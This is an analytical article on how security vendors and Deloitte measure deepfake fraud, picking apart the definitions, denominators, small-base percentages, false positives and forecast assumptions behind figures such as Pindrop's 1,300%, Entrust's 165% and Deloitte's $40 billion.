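# Deepfake fraud statistics from security vendors and the disputes over their reliability

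## Who publishes deepfake fraud figures, and the three kinds of figure

Deepfake fraud statistics are estimates of how often criminals use AI-made faces and voices to deceive banks and other businesses, and how much money they take. A deepfake is audio, video or an image generated or altered with AI to pass as a real person, although many of the companies that publish the statistics use the word more broadly. Most of these companies are vendors of fraud detection, voice authentication or identity verification, and their numbers usually come from that business.

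A recent example is the 165% rise in deepfake detections in Entrust's *2027 Identity Fraud Report*, which the press reported on 18 November 2026. Entrust, an American security company, also said it detected one deepfake every three minutes. Both figures are based on what its systems flagged while checking people's identities for its customers between September 2025 and August 2026. One every three minutes is about 175,000 a year, which, after a 165% rise, implies about 66,000 the year before. Neither figure shows how many other deepfakes got through, how many of the flagged people were genuine, or whether anyone lost money.

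### The publishers and the people who quote them

Pindrop, an Atlanta company, sells software that analyses calls to the call centres of banks, insurers and retailers. The software authenticates callers by voice and flags calls that look fraudulent. Pindrop's published figures are based largely on those flags.

Sumsub, a London company, sells identity verification to crypto exchanges, payment firms and similar businesses. When someone signs up with one of these businesses, they photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and the software checks whether both are genuine and show the same person. Onfido, another British company, sold much the same service until Entrust bought it in 2024. Entrust continued Onfido's yearly fraud report under its own name.

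Regula makes identity verification software and equipment for examining passports and other documents. Its best-known deepfake figures come from surveys of businesses. Deloitte, unlike the other publishers, is an accounting and consulting firm that advises banks, not mainly a seller of detection software. Its Center for Financial Services produced the widely cited forecast of $40 billion in US fraud losses by 2027.

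Other publications repeat these figures, sometimes secondhand. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) took Entrust's 165% figure from another news site's account of the report. Academics also cite vendor reports. *IDSPACE* (2026), a technical report on generating test documents for identity checks, cites Onfido's fraud report for 2024, and *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) cites Entrust's for 2025.

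*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how identity checks shut out blind and low-vision people, gives Deloitte's forecast and a 700% rise in deepfake incidents at financial technology firms as background to tighter checks at the US Social Security Administration. The sentence with the 700% figure has no citation. Vendors also quote figures from outside their own data. Persona, which sells identity verification, quoted Deloitte's forecast in its fraud review for early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Potential for deepfake audio, video to warp reality*.

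### Detection counts, surveys and forecasts

A detection count starts with the calls or identity checks that a vendor's customers send through its software. The software scores each one, and those that fail a threshold set by the vendor or the customer are counted. The result is a number of flagged attempts, or a share of some larger total.

Persona has been unusually open about how it reached its figure. For its report on the first half of 2026, it began with selfies that had failed its liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. It then dropped failures caused by bad lighting or a covered face, which left slightly more than 27 million. Persona itself lists the weaknesses of this total. Customers choose their own thresholds, so a selfie that fails at one company might pass at another. Persona treated every remaining failure as fraud and counted each attempt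 separately, so one person or bot trying a thousand times adds a thousand to the total.

Such a count also misses fakes that the software accepts as genuine and fraud against businesses that use a different vendor or none. When the count rises, an outsider cannot easily tell whether fraud has increased, detection has improved or the vendor has signed more customers. Adding two vendors' totals together does not give a picture of the market either. Persona's 27 million include about 6.4 million selfies with AI-generated content from early 2026 alone, some 36 times the number of deepfakes that Entrust's rate implies for a full year. The companies serve different customers and may well differ in what they call a deepfake and how they treat repeated attempts, so the gap may not mean that fraudsters prefer Persona's customers.

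In surveys, a vendor or polling firm asks managers whether their company has encountered a deepfake and what it cost, or asks consumers whether someone has tried to trick them. The resulting figure is a percentage of respondents or the average loss they recall. It reflects what people believe happened. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* acknowledges that answers to its own consumer survey are "still personal interpretations" even where they match attack patterns.

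This difficulty is worse than usual with deepfakes because a good one goes unnoticed. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) mentions a 2025 experiment in which participants correctly identified an AI-generated voice only around 60% of the time. A manager fooled by a cloned voice will answer "no" in good faith when a survey asks about deepfakes, and another may blame AI for an ordinary impersonator. People with a fraud problem also have more reason to take part in a survey about fraud, which can skew the results.

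Some publications mix the two kinds. Sumsub's *Identity Fraud Report 2025-2026* (2025) draws on fraud attempts the company analysed, a survey of fraud and risk professionals, and a survey of end users. A percentage quoted from it could be a share of identity checks or of survey responses, and people who quote it do not always say which.

A forecast applies an assumed growth rate to a starting amount: future amount = starting amount × (1 + yearly growth)^years. Deloitte's $40 billion figure is a forecast. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Over four years, growth of 20% a year roughly doubles the starting amount, while 40% a year nearly quadruples it. A forecast can help a bank plan its budget, but it is not evidence that the losses have occurred, and any error in the starting amount carries over into the result.

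### Attempts, losses and percentages

An attempt is a flagged or confirmed try at fraud, whether or not it worked. A success is an attempt that got past the check. A loss is money that actually went missing. A success doesn't always cause a loss, because a fraudster may open an account under a false name and be locked out before moving any funds. Exposure is a vendor's estimate of the money at risk, and it can be many times the loss. Detection counts are nearly always counts of attempts, most of which the software stopped.

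Growth is the change in a number relative to its earlier value, or new/old − 1. Suppose a vendor checks a million identities a year and flags 10 deepfakes in the first year and 110 in the second. Growth is 110/10 − 1 = 10, or 1,000%, while deepfakes' share of all checks has risen from 0.001% to 0.011%. If forged paper documents rose from 20,000 to 22,000 over the same period, they grew by only 10% but added 2,000 cases, compared with 100 for deepfakes. When the starting number is low (a small base), a modest absolute rise gives a very large percentage.

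False positives, which are genuine people or calls that the software wrongly flags, could also inflate the same imaginary vendor's count. If an update in the second year made the software flag one genuine customer in every 10,000, it would add about 100 cases, raising the count from 10 to about 110 with no new fraud. Where real deepfakes are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true ones, so an unreviewed count needs a published error rate beside it.

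A share also needs a stated denominator, the total that it is a share of. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026) uses failed checks as its denominator. If 5% of all checks fail, deepfakes appear in one check in 2,000. News coverage of the same data, Lagonsin's *Deepfake fraud attacks rise 180% as identity checks fail* (2026), put the growth figure in the headline, which is a larger and more alarming number. The two figures are compatible. If the number of failed checks had held steady, a 180% rise would have taken deepfakes from about one failure in 280 to one in 100.

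Fraud rates can differ widely even when their denominators sound alike. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from another identity verification vendor, puts fraud at 22.49% of crypto verifications in the first half of 2026, whereas Entrust reports 5.8% for the crypto industry. Some of that gap may be real, since the two companies serve different exchanges and their figures cover different months, but a fourfold difference suggests that they are not measuring the same thing.

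Entrust gives no denominator for its 165% rise in deepfake detections. The same report puts the growth of injection attacks, in which footage reaches the identity check without passing through the device's camera, at 224% by volume in one chapter and 40% by rate in another. If both figures describe the same attacks, and if "rate" means a share of all checks, then the number of checks grew by a factor of about 2.3 (3.24/1.40). Deepfake detections grew by a factor of 2.65, so their share of all checks would have risen by only about 15%. This estimate depends on a guess about what Entrust means by "rate", so it does not correct the 165% figure, but it does show that a vendor's own growth could account for most of a rise like this one.

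Vendors' counts rarely separate fakes made with open tools from those made with closed tools, although which kind fraudsters use matters for policy. An open tool is a generative model whose code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they use it. A closed tool is available only through its owner's service, where the owner can monitor and block users.

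### What vendors call a deepfake

These publications define "deepfake" differently. Entrust's *Rise of Sophisticated Fraud and Deepfakes at Scale* (2024) used the word narrowly, for a selfie or video digitally manipulated so that the face appears to be another person's. In February 2026, Persona (2026) defined a deepfake as an AI-made image, audio clip or video of a real person. It usually classes wholly AI-generated faces as synthetic faces or face morphs (blends of several people's photos), while acknowledging that others call them deepfakes. LexisNexis Risk Solutions includes forged documents in its definition. Pindrop, which focuses on phone calls, has a category of "non-live" calls that includes replayed recordings as well as synthetic voices, and a replayed recording of a real person may involve no AI.

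What counts as a deepfake can determine the headline figure. Shufti projected that deepfake identity fraud would grow by 495% in 2026. According to Security Management, wholly synthetic faces made up 42.3% of this fraud in 2025, manipulated live video 28.1%, face swaps 17.6% and AI-made documents 11.9%. Shufti expected fraud using AI-made documents to grow by 3,892% and fraud using synthetic faces by around 73%.

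With the 2025 total set at 100, documents account for about 463 points of the projected 495-point increase, or 94%. Synthetic faces add about 31 points. Live video and face swaps, the two categories closest to the everyday sense of "deepfake", together add roughly one point, which is almost no growth. Persona's definition excludes both documents and synthetic faces, so under it the same projection would have shown a flat trend.

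Vendors also have to decide how to classify genuine footage used for fraud. A fraudster can submit a stolen or purchased video of a real person, which a search for traces of AI won't detect. Entrust separates such material from deepfakes in its latest report. Persona sorts failed selfies by content and by method of delivery. Of its 27 million failed selfies, 76.5% involved no AI-generated content, so calling them all "deepfake attempts" would overstate the number about fourfold. Among injection attacks, about 2.8 million selfies involved no AI-generated content, compared with about 950,000 that did.

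In September 2026 Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published the Digital Taxonomy of Fraud, a classification intended to improve on the single word "deepfake". According to Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, it is meant to give the industry a common language for describing selfie fraud. Persona writes on its *Research* page that the partners also made a dataset, and that the work matches "the real-world fraud attacks we see every day".

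Those are the attacks that reach Persona's customers and that Persona detects. Persona is itself a vendor, with clients including OpenAI, Instacart and Twilio, and it has publicised its own figure of a 50-fold increase in deepfakes, as Biometric Update's *Persona powers up its IDV solution as deepfake workplace fraud surges* reported. FS-ISAC, a consortium of financial firms that share information on cyber threats, made an earlier attempt at a shared scheme. Its *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* sorts the threats into nine classes, and its scope extends to false information used to manipulate markets. Persona's categories are narrower and could suit identity checks better, but they will make vendors' counts comparable only if its competitors agree to re-sort their own detections the same way.

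## What detection companies count: Pindrop, Sumsub and Onfido

The most quoted figure for phone fraud is a 1,300% rise in deepfake attacks during 2024. It comes from Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), which describes a rise from one attack every two days to seven a day. That is a 14-fold increase, so the percentage is correct. In the press release for the report, however, Pindrop (2025) put the starting point at one attack per month. That would be a 210-fold increase, or about 20,900%, which contradicts the 1,300% given in the same sentence of the release.

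The release's subtitle also wrongly lists a 107% rise at retailers under "synthetic voice attacks". In the report, 107% is the growth of all phone fraud against retailers. The 475% rise for insurers does refer to synthetic voices, but it started from a small base. Pindrop put machine-made voice attacks on insurers at about one every other day in the last quarter of 2024, or roughly 46 in the quarter. If the 475% applies to the same attacks, there were about eight in the first quarter.

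### Non-live calls

Pindrop's other large figure for 2024 is a 680% rise in the share of non-live calls, which its software flags as containing a synthetic voice or a replayed recording. Pindrop writes that these went from 0.12% of all calls in early 2024 to 0.94% by the end of the year, but 0.94% is the average for the whole year. The quarterly shares were 0.12%, 0.28%, 0.92% and 2.11%, so the 680% figure understates the rise within the year, which was nearly 18-fold.

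Most of these calls were replays, which need not involve AI. Replays made up 0.61 points of the 0.94%, and synthetic voices made up 0.33. Pindrop notes that a television or radio playing behind the caller can set off a replay flag, and that some people use a synthetic voice because of a disability or to protect their privacy. Pindrop had made a similar point in its 2024 report, which Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* quotes as saying that a deepfake, "by itself, may not be an indicator of fraud".

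Pindrop presents the 0.33% in one chapter as the synthetic share for the fourth quarter, up 173% since the first, but in another as part of the full-year total. Growth of 173% to 0.33% implies a first-quarter share of 0.12%, which is the share for all non-live calls in that quarter, including replays. Either early 2024 had almost no replays, in which case replays account for most of the later growth in non-live calls, or Pindrop compared synthetic calls in the fourth quarter with synthetic calls and replays combined in the first.

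### What a million calls contain

In 2024, Pindrop found fraud in one of every 599 calls, up 26% from one in 756 the year before. Synthetic or replayed voices accounted for 0.90% of confirmed fraud over the year and 1.95% in its last quarter.

At those rates, a million calls include about 1,670 fraud calls, about 15 of which use a machine-made voice. The software flags 9,400 of the million as non-live. So roughly one flagged call in 630 is a confirmed fraud, almost the same as the rate of about one in 600 for all calls. On these figures, a non-live flag gave a bank almost no information about whether the caller was a fraudster.

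The calculation combines different samples. The fraud rate comes from 79 customers and the non-live share from more than 130 million calls. Pindrop's quarterly fraud shares cover only the part of a call that a human agent handled. The total of confirmed fraud may also miss cloned voices that fooled everyone. But even if investigators missed nine out of ten such cases, only about 150 of the 9,400 flagged calls, or less than 2%, would be fraudulent.

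The same rates applied to 130 million calls give about 1,950 frauds a year involving a machine-made voice, or five a day. That is close to the seven a day in Pindrop's headline, whereas flagged calls would number about 3,300 a day. The 1,300% figure therefore probably describes something close to confirmed fraud, which makes it better evidence of crime than the 680% figure, although it reflects only a handful of calls a day.

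### False positives

When Pindrop launched its detector in February 2024, *Pindrop® Pulse for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Gupta, 2024) reported a detection rate of 99% for voices from known generating tools and over 90% for voices from unfamiliar ones, with a false positive rate of "less than 1%". A 1% rate would produce 10,000 false flags in a million genuine calls, more than the 9,400 flags that Pindrop's software raised in total. The published figure therefore does not rule out that nearly all the flags were mistakes.

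Pindrop's own data allow a tighter limit on the error rate. In the first quarter of 2024, the software flagged 0.12% of calls, so it wrongly flagged at most 1,200 in a million. If the error rate stayed at or below that level all year, at least 8,200 of the 9,400 flags were real replays or synthetic voices. The rate may have risen, though, because Pindrop was retraining the software during the same months.

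There is one outside test, in which NPR, the American public radio network, gave detectors 84 clips of five to eight seconds. About half were cloned voices of its reporters and the rest were real broadcasts. Pindrop reports that its software classified 81 correctly and caught every fake, so all three errors were on genuine clips, about 7% of the genuine ones. With so few clips, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Short radio clips also differ from phone calls, so the result is weak evidence about call centres. It does show that a vendor can advertise 96.4% accuracy when all its errors are real voices flagged as fake.

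### From +162% to +1,680%

In the 2025 report, Pindrop also predicted that machine-made voices' share of fraud would grow by 162% by the end of 2025, from 0.8% to 2.1%, and that non-live calls' share of all calls would grow by 155%, from 0.9% to 2.3%. The two shares had already reached 1.95% and 2.11% in the last quarter of 2024, so the predicted growth from that quarter was less than 10% for each.

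Pindrop also predicted that phone fraud as a whole would rise 8%, to one call in 584. Its chart starts from one in 629 for 2024, but it reports one in 599 elsewhere. From one in 599, the rise would be under 3%.

| Published | Period | Growth | What Pindrop says it counted | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2023 to 2024 | +1,300% | Deepfake attacks | One every two days |
| June 2025 (forecast) | 2024 to 2025 | +162% | Machine-made voices' share of fraud | 0.8% |
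| February 2026 | 2025 | +1,210% | "AI fraud (or non-live fraud)" | Not given |
| September 2026 | Q4 2024 to June 2026 | +1,680% | "AI-driven attacks" | Not given |

Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that AI fraud rose 1,210% "by December 2025", far more than forecast, but gives no count or share for the start or end of the period. It also says deepfake attacks rose 880% in 2024 and cites the 2025 report, which instead gives figures of 1,300% and 680%. The sample may also have changed. A spokesperson told CFO Dive that the new analysis covered over 50 major US customers, compared with 79 for the earlier fraud rate.

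Pindrop found that non-live fraud at retailers rose 56% in November alone, while fraud by live callers fell 69%. With swings that large, a comparison ending in December, during the holiday shopping season, may give a very different result from one ending in June. KnowBe4's *AI-Driven Fraud Surged by 1200% in December 2025* (2026) presented the year's increase as a spike in a single month.

The latest figure is growth of 1,680% from the last quarter of 2024 through June 2026. It comes from a press release about a survey of security leaders, reproduced in IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026). If it has the same starting point as the 1,210% figure, AI fraud rose 36% in the first half of 2026, from 13.1 to 17.8 times its starting level. On that assumption, growth slowed sharply even though the headline percentage rose.

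Human voices still account for most phone fraud, even with 1,210% growth in AI fraud. Pindrop estimates that other fraud grew 195% in 2025. Machine-made voices had a 1.95% share of fraud in late 2024, and these growth rates (13.1-fold and 2.95-fold) would raise it to about 8%. CFO Dive's report that AI fraud had "outpaced traditional fraud" could therefore be true only of growth rates.

### Sumsub

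For its 2025–2026 report, Sumsub (2025) analysed more than four million fraud attempts from 2024 and 2025. The findings cover only countries with significant activity on its platform, and the charts include only customers who had consented. The overall fraud rate fell from 2.6% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, but was still above the 2023 rate of 2.0%.

Sumsub's headline figure was a 180% rise in "sophisticated" fraud, by which it means multi-step attacks. The figure measures the growth in these attacks' share of all identity fraud, which went from 10% to 28%. Overall fraud fell from 2.6% of checks to 2.2%, so the rise per check was smaller, at 137%, from 0.26% of checks (10% of 2.6%) to about 0.62% (28% of 2.2%). Simpler fraud fell by about a third over the same period, from 2.34% of checks to 1.58%. The World Economic Forum (2025) described the change as a redistribution of risk, which fits these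 numbers better than "+180%" does.

Multi-step fraud is also a much wider category than deepfakes. Sumsub puts deepfakes at 11% of first-party fraud, in which the person being verified is the fraudster, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether that figure comes from its checks or its survey. AI-assisted forgeries rose from 0% to 2% of fake documents, and a rise from zero can't be expressed as a percentage increase.

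Sumsub's country figures are harder to use. It reported a 2,100% rise in deepfakes for the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, where the starting number was probably small. The Herald Ghana's *Deepfake incidents rise 88% in Nigeria, 74% in Ghana* (November 2026) reported new Sumsub figures, including rises of 291% in Côte d'Ivoire and 88% in Nigeria. The percentages alone do not show which of the two countries has more deepfakes.

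Rates are more informative because a gambling company can compare them with its own. *Africa Becomes Global iGaming Fraud Hotspot as AI-Driven Identity Fraud Surges* (Africa Business, 2026) reports that Sumsub put the fraud rate for online gambling in early 2026 at 2.54% in Africa and 1.14% in Europe. Those figures cover all identity fraud, with no separate rate for deepfakes.

### Onfido and Entrust

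Onfido reported that deepfake attempts rose about 3,000% in 2023, to 31 times the 2022 level. People usually quote the increase without the 2022 number, but a later figure gives a rough upper limit for it. Entrust, which by then owned Onfido, reported a deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024, or about 105,000 that year. If the 2023 total was no higher than that, the 2022 total was at most about 3,400, or about nine a day across all of Onfido's customers.

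The figure of 105,000 is hard to reconcile with Entrust's later figures. Entrust (2025) reported in November that deepfaked selfies had risen 58% and that deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts, a category that also includes masks and photos of screens. A 58% rise on 105,000 would be about 166,000. But the latest report gives one deepfake every three minutes after a 165% rise, which puts the previous year's total at only about 66,000. Rounding cannot explain a gap that large. Entrust may have counted selfies in one year and all deepfakes in another, or changed its method. Until it publishes the counts, readers cannot safely compound its yearly percentages.

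Entrust's 2027 report found that 93.5% of deepfakes were in financial services, with a 714% increase at digital-first banks. Deepfakes rose 2,200% in the Americas, 462% in Europe and 116% in Asia Pacific. The increase in the Americas also started from a small base. Europe had the largest share and Asia Pacific the second largest, so the Americas had at most a third of the roughly 175,000 deepfakes, or about 58,000. A 2,200% rise means 23 times as many, so the Americas had at most about 2,500 the year before.

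The regional figures are also hard to reconcile with the global one. If these three regions covered every detection and Europe had the most, the global rise would be at least 212%, rather than the reported 165%. Either a sizeable share of the earlier year's deepfakes came from elsewhere, such as Africa or the Middle East, or Entrust calculated the regional and global figures differently.

### How customers, detectors and definitions move the numbers

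When a vendor gains customers, its counts rise even if fraud per check stays the same. Entrust's figures on social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates a genuine user, show this clearly. Reports of social engineering rose 75-fold in two years, while their share of all reports rose 12-fold, from 0.34% to 4.06%. Total reports must therefore have grown more than sixfold, or about 2.5-fold a year. If "reports" means the checks that Entrust handles, this supports the earlier estimate that the vendor's own growth accounts for most of the 165% rise in deepfakes it reported.

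Rates are more reliable than counts, but a change in the mix of customers can still affect them. Sumsub's global fraud rate fell by about 15%, yet it reported that the rate fell less in Europe (14.6%) and North America (5.5%) and rose in Africa, Asia Pacific and the Middle East. Either the rate fell sharply in Latin America, the one region not listed, or Sumsub was doing more of its business in places with little fraud.

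The best way to remove this effect is to follow the same customers over time. Pindrop did this for four financial institutions and found that non-live calls rose by an average of 354% from 2023 to 2024. At one institution they rose from 0.10% to 1.18% of calls, which accounts for most of that average. At the other three they rose by about 48%, 117% and 170%. Pindrop chose the four institutions, and the increases are well below its headline figures, but they are good evidence that new customers don't explain all of the growth.

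Better detectors also raise counts, because they catch fakes that earlier versions missed. Pindrop trained its software on 120 voice-generating tools in 2023 and over 500 in 2024. But in its own tests, training on a new tool raises the detection rate from about 90% to 99%, which would increase the count by only a tenth. Retraining could explain an 18-fold rise only if the older software performed far worse on real calls than in tests, or if the newer software produces many more false alarms.

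Changes in definitions can have the largest effect. Entrust grades forged documents as easy, medium or hard to detect, and the medium grade rose from about 2% of document fraud to 39% in one year. Entrust (2026) announced this as a 20-fold surge in sophisticated document fraud. Either a rapid improvement in forgeries or a change in how Entrust grades them could explain the jump.

Pindrop has also changed its wording. The "non-live" calls in its 2025 report were synthetic voices and replays. In *AI Fraud Is Surging* (2026), Pindrop explains that the data behind the 1,210% also include modulated voices, such as a caller using an app to change pitch. In the 2025 report, Pindrop found some form of voice manipulation, including modulation, in 952 (23%) of 4,215 confirmed fraud calls at nine financial institutions. Synthetic and replayed voices alone accounted for 0.90%. Pindrop may have used the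 wider definition at both the start and end of its 2025 comparison. If it used the wider definition only at the end, that change alone could produce a 25-fold rise, about twice the one it reported.

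## Estimates of money lost: Deloitte's forecast and the business surveys

The best-known dollar estimate is Deloitte's May 2024 forecast that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027.

### How Deloitte reached $40 billion

Deloitte started from the 26 types of crime tracked by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. Deloitte gave each type a "generative AI fraud risk" score, based on past trends and the views of its own fraud specialists. It then assumed a growth rate for each type up to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for how widely criminals take up generative AI. The article gives neither the scores nor the growth rates, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculation or see which assumptions most affect the forecast.

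The $40 billion that people usually quote comes from Deloitte's aggressive scenario. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative figure at about $22 billion, and Richardson (2024), in *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*, gives $30 billion for the base case, a quarter less than the aggressive figure. Starting from $12.3 billion in 2023, the conservative, base and aggressive scenarios imply growth of roughly 16%, 25% and 34% a year.

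Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32%, which doesn't quite match its $40 billion forecast. At that rate, $12.3 billion grows to $37.3 billion in four years (12.3 × 1.32⁴), and reaching $40 billion takes about 34%. Deloitte may have rounded up to $40 billion. The discrepancy is small compared with the $18 billion gap between its highest and lowest scenarios.

### What the $40 billion covers

Deloitte's $40 billion forecast starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, which is close to the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year, so it cannot be the cost of AI-enabled fraud alone. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* put those losses at $12.5 billion, and the 26 crime types listed in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) add up to $12.35 billion for 2023. Many readers still take the $40 billion to be the cost of AI-enabled fraud. Biometric Update's headline reads that way,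 and Richardson writes that "fraud from generative AI" will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023.

That sum counts losses whether or not the criminals used AI, including $4.57 billion from investment scams, $653 million from romance and similar scams, $310 million from undelivered goods and unpaid bills, and $60 million from ransomware. The $40 billion could all be AI fraud only if AI were behind every internet crime reported in 2023. Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, told Durrett (2025), in *Under attack*, that its starting point was US fraud losses in general.

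Quartz called the $40 billion "banking losses", which is also too narrow. People and businesses report these losses to the FBI, and much of the loss does not fall on banks. In 2025, more than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency.

Deloitte's article doesn't forecast losses without generative AI, so readers can't tell how much of the $40 billion Deloitte attributes to AI. Past growth is a poor substitute for that forecast because it varied so much. Reported losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 37% a year. At that rate they would reach about $45 billion in 2027, more than in Deloitte's aggressive scenario. But they grew only 22% in 2023, and at that rate they would reach about $28 billion. So the $40 billion could include a large AI effect or none, depending on which trend would have continued without generative AI.

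### The forecast against reported losses

Two more years of FBI data are now available. The base path in this table assumes steady growth from $12.3 billion to $30 billion.

| Year | Base path (25% a year) | Deloitte's stated 32% a year | FBI total, all internet crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3bn | $12.3bn | $12.5bn | Not tracked |
| 2024 | $15.4bn | $16.2bn | $16.6bn | Not tracked |
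| 2025 | $19.2bn | $21.4bn | $20.9bn | $0.89bn |
| 2027 | $30.0bn | $37.3bn | – | – |

Reported losses have stayed close to the path of 32% annual growth, although growth slowed from 33% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. They would have to grow 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach $40 billion. If they kept growing 26% a year, they would reach about $33 billion.

Deloitte's forecast of total losses has been fairly accurate so far, but that does not show that AI caused the rise, because losses can grow for many other reasons. In 2025, for example, the number of complaints rose 17%, while the average loss per complaint rose only 7%. More complaints could mean more crime or more victims who know where to report it.

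An FBI spokesperson told Durrett that AI was behind the surge in losses since 2020. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because losses roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, and ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public only in November 2022.

A better test is whether losses grew fastest in the crimes where AI should help criminals most. Deloitte's example was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment sent to the wrong account. The FBI's definition also covers impersonation by phone and in virtual meetings, so it would include the Hong Kong case that opens Deloitte's article, in which an employee sent $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

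Deloitte estimated that generative AI email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. Reported losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of about 3%. Even if the $11.5 billion covers all such fraud, with or without AI, losses would have to nearly quadruple from 2025 to 2027 to reach it.

Other crimes drove the increase since 2023, with investment scams accounting for about half of it and fake technical support for another 15%. Criminals may well use AI in both, but Deloitte's forecast matches the total and is far off for the one crime that Deloitte gave a separate figure for.

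Deloitte's second forecast projects slower growth. It uses data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to project losses from scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves. Deloitte expected these losses to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven scams outpace defences. Those figures imply growth of about 16% and 22% a year. Even the higher rate is below the one in the base case of Deloitte's 2024 forecast, but the second forecast covers a narrower set of frauds, so it does not replace the first.

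### Losses that victims connect with AI

The FBI began tracking AI in its complaint data in 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. Even if AI caused all of these losses, they would explain only about 11% of the rise in total losses since 2023.

The FBI includes any complaint that refers to AI, so its figure can be too low or too high. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", since victims often don't know that a voice or message was generated by AI. But if someone lost money in a bogus fund that claimed to trade with AI and mentioned this in a complaint, the whole loss would count, even if the scammers had used no AI.

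Investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI compares this with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap could also mean that most investment scammers did not use AI.

The $893 million includes scams in which a chatbot only wrote the messages, so it is not a deepfake total either. The FBI gives a few narrower figures. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. AI-related employment scams, including those in which job applicants disguise their voices or faces, cost almost $13 million, although the FBI notes that these applicants usually want access to a company's network rather than money. Businesses reported losing $30 million to AI-related email compromise, 1% of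 all losses from that crime. If Deloitte's $11.5 billion refers only to email fraud that uses AI, the $30 million would have to grow about 380-fold in two years to reach that figure.

### What victim reports leave out

The FTC told Congress of a similar rise in the fraud losses that consumers reported, from over $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. The 2025 total included $7.9 billion lost to investment scams and more than $3.5 billion lost to impostors. The impostor category is the closer match to deepfakes, but it includes every scammer who pretends to be a bank, an official or a relative, by any method.

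Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some victims twice. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. In the same article, FTC official Lois Greisman attributes the jump in losses partly to a sharp increase in consumers reporting losses of $100,000 or more. A fairly small number of very large losses can therefore move the national total.

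Both agencies miss victims who never report. When the FBI broke into the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had gone to law enforcement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for this. It puts the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the federation appears to have applied the same multiplier to everything.

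Using a single multiplier assumes that victims of AI fraud report as often as other victims, and that people who lose $100,000 report as often as people who lose $100. If larger losses are more likely to reach the FBI, multiplying the dollar total by seven overstates the true cost. The federation also writes that AI fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the FBI's overall total already includes AI-related complaints. Even $6.3 billion is less than a sixth of $40 billion.

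### Surveys of businesses

Surveys can reach companies that never contact the FBI, and they produce much larger figures. Regula's best-known figure, from *The Deepfake Trends 2024*, is an average loss to deepfakes of about $450,000 per company, rising to around $600,000 in financial services. Sapio Research, a polling firm, questioned 575 business decision-makers for the report in Germany, Mexico, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the US. About half reported encountering audio deepfakes, and about half reported encountering video deepfakes.

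The FBI received 135 complaints of AI-related email compromise in 2025, with an average loss of about $224,000. Regula's figure is twice that, although a company's survey answer could cover several incidents.

Pindrop's *2026 Deepfake Readiness Index*, published in September, surveyed 250 security leaders at US companies with at least 1,000 employees. According to the press release reproduced by IT Business Net, 74% had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack in the past year. Nearly half of this group reported costs of $500,000 or more, and one in four reported at least $1 million from a single incident.

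The 74% combines confirmed and suspected attacks, and the release does not separate them. Only 10% of respondents, about 25 companies, had tools built to deal with deepfakes. About 185 reported an attack, so at least 160 of those reports came from companies without such tools. Some of these companies will have confirmed the attack in other ways, for instance by calling the person whose voice they had heard. Others may have mistaken an ordinary impostor for a deepfake.

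The dollar figures are total costs, which include repairs and staff time as well as money lost. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, calls them losses at one point and explains the wider definition at another. The difference can be large. Durrett cites a LexisNexis survey of 569 risk executives, which found that each dollar lost to fraud costs a US company $4.60 in total. At that ratio, an incident with a total cost of $1 million would involve about $217,000 in stolen money. A failed attack could also be expensive if it led to a long investigation.

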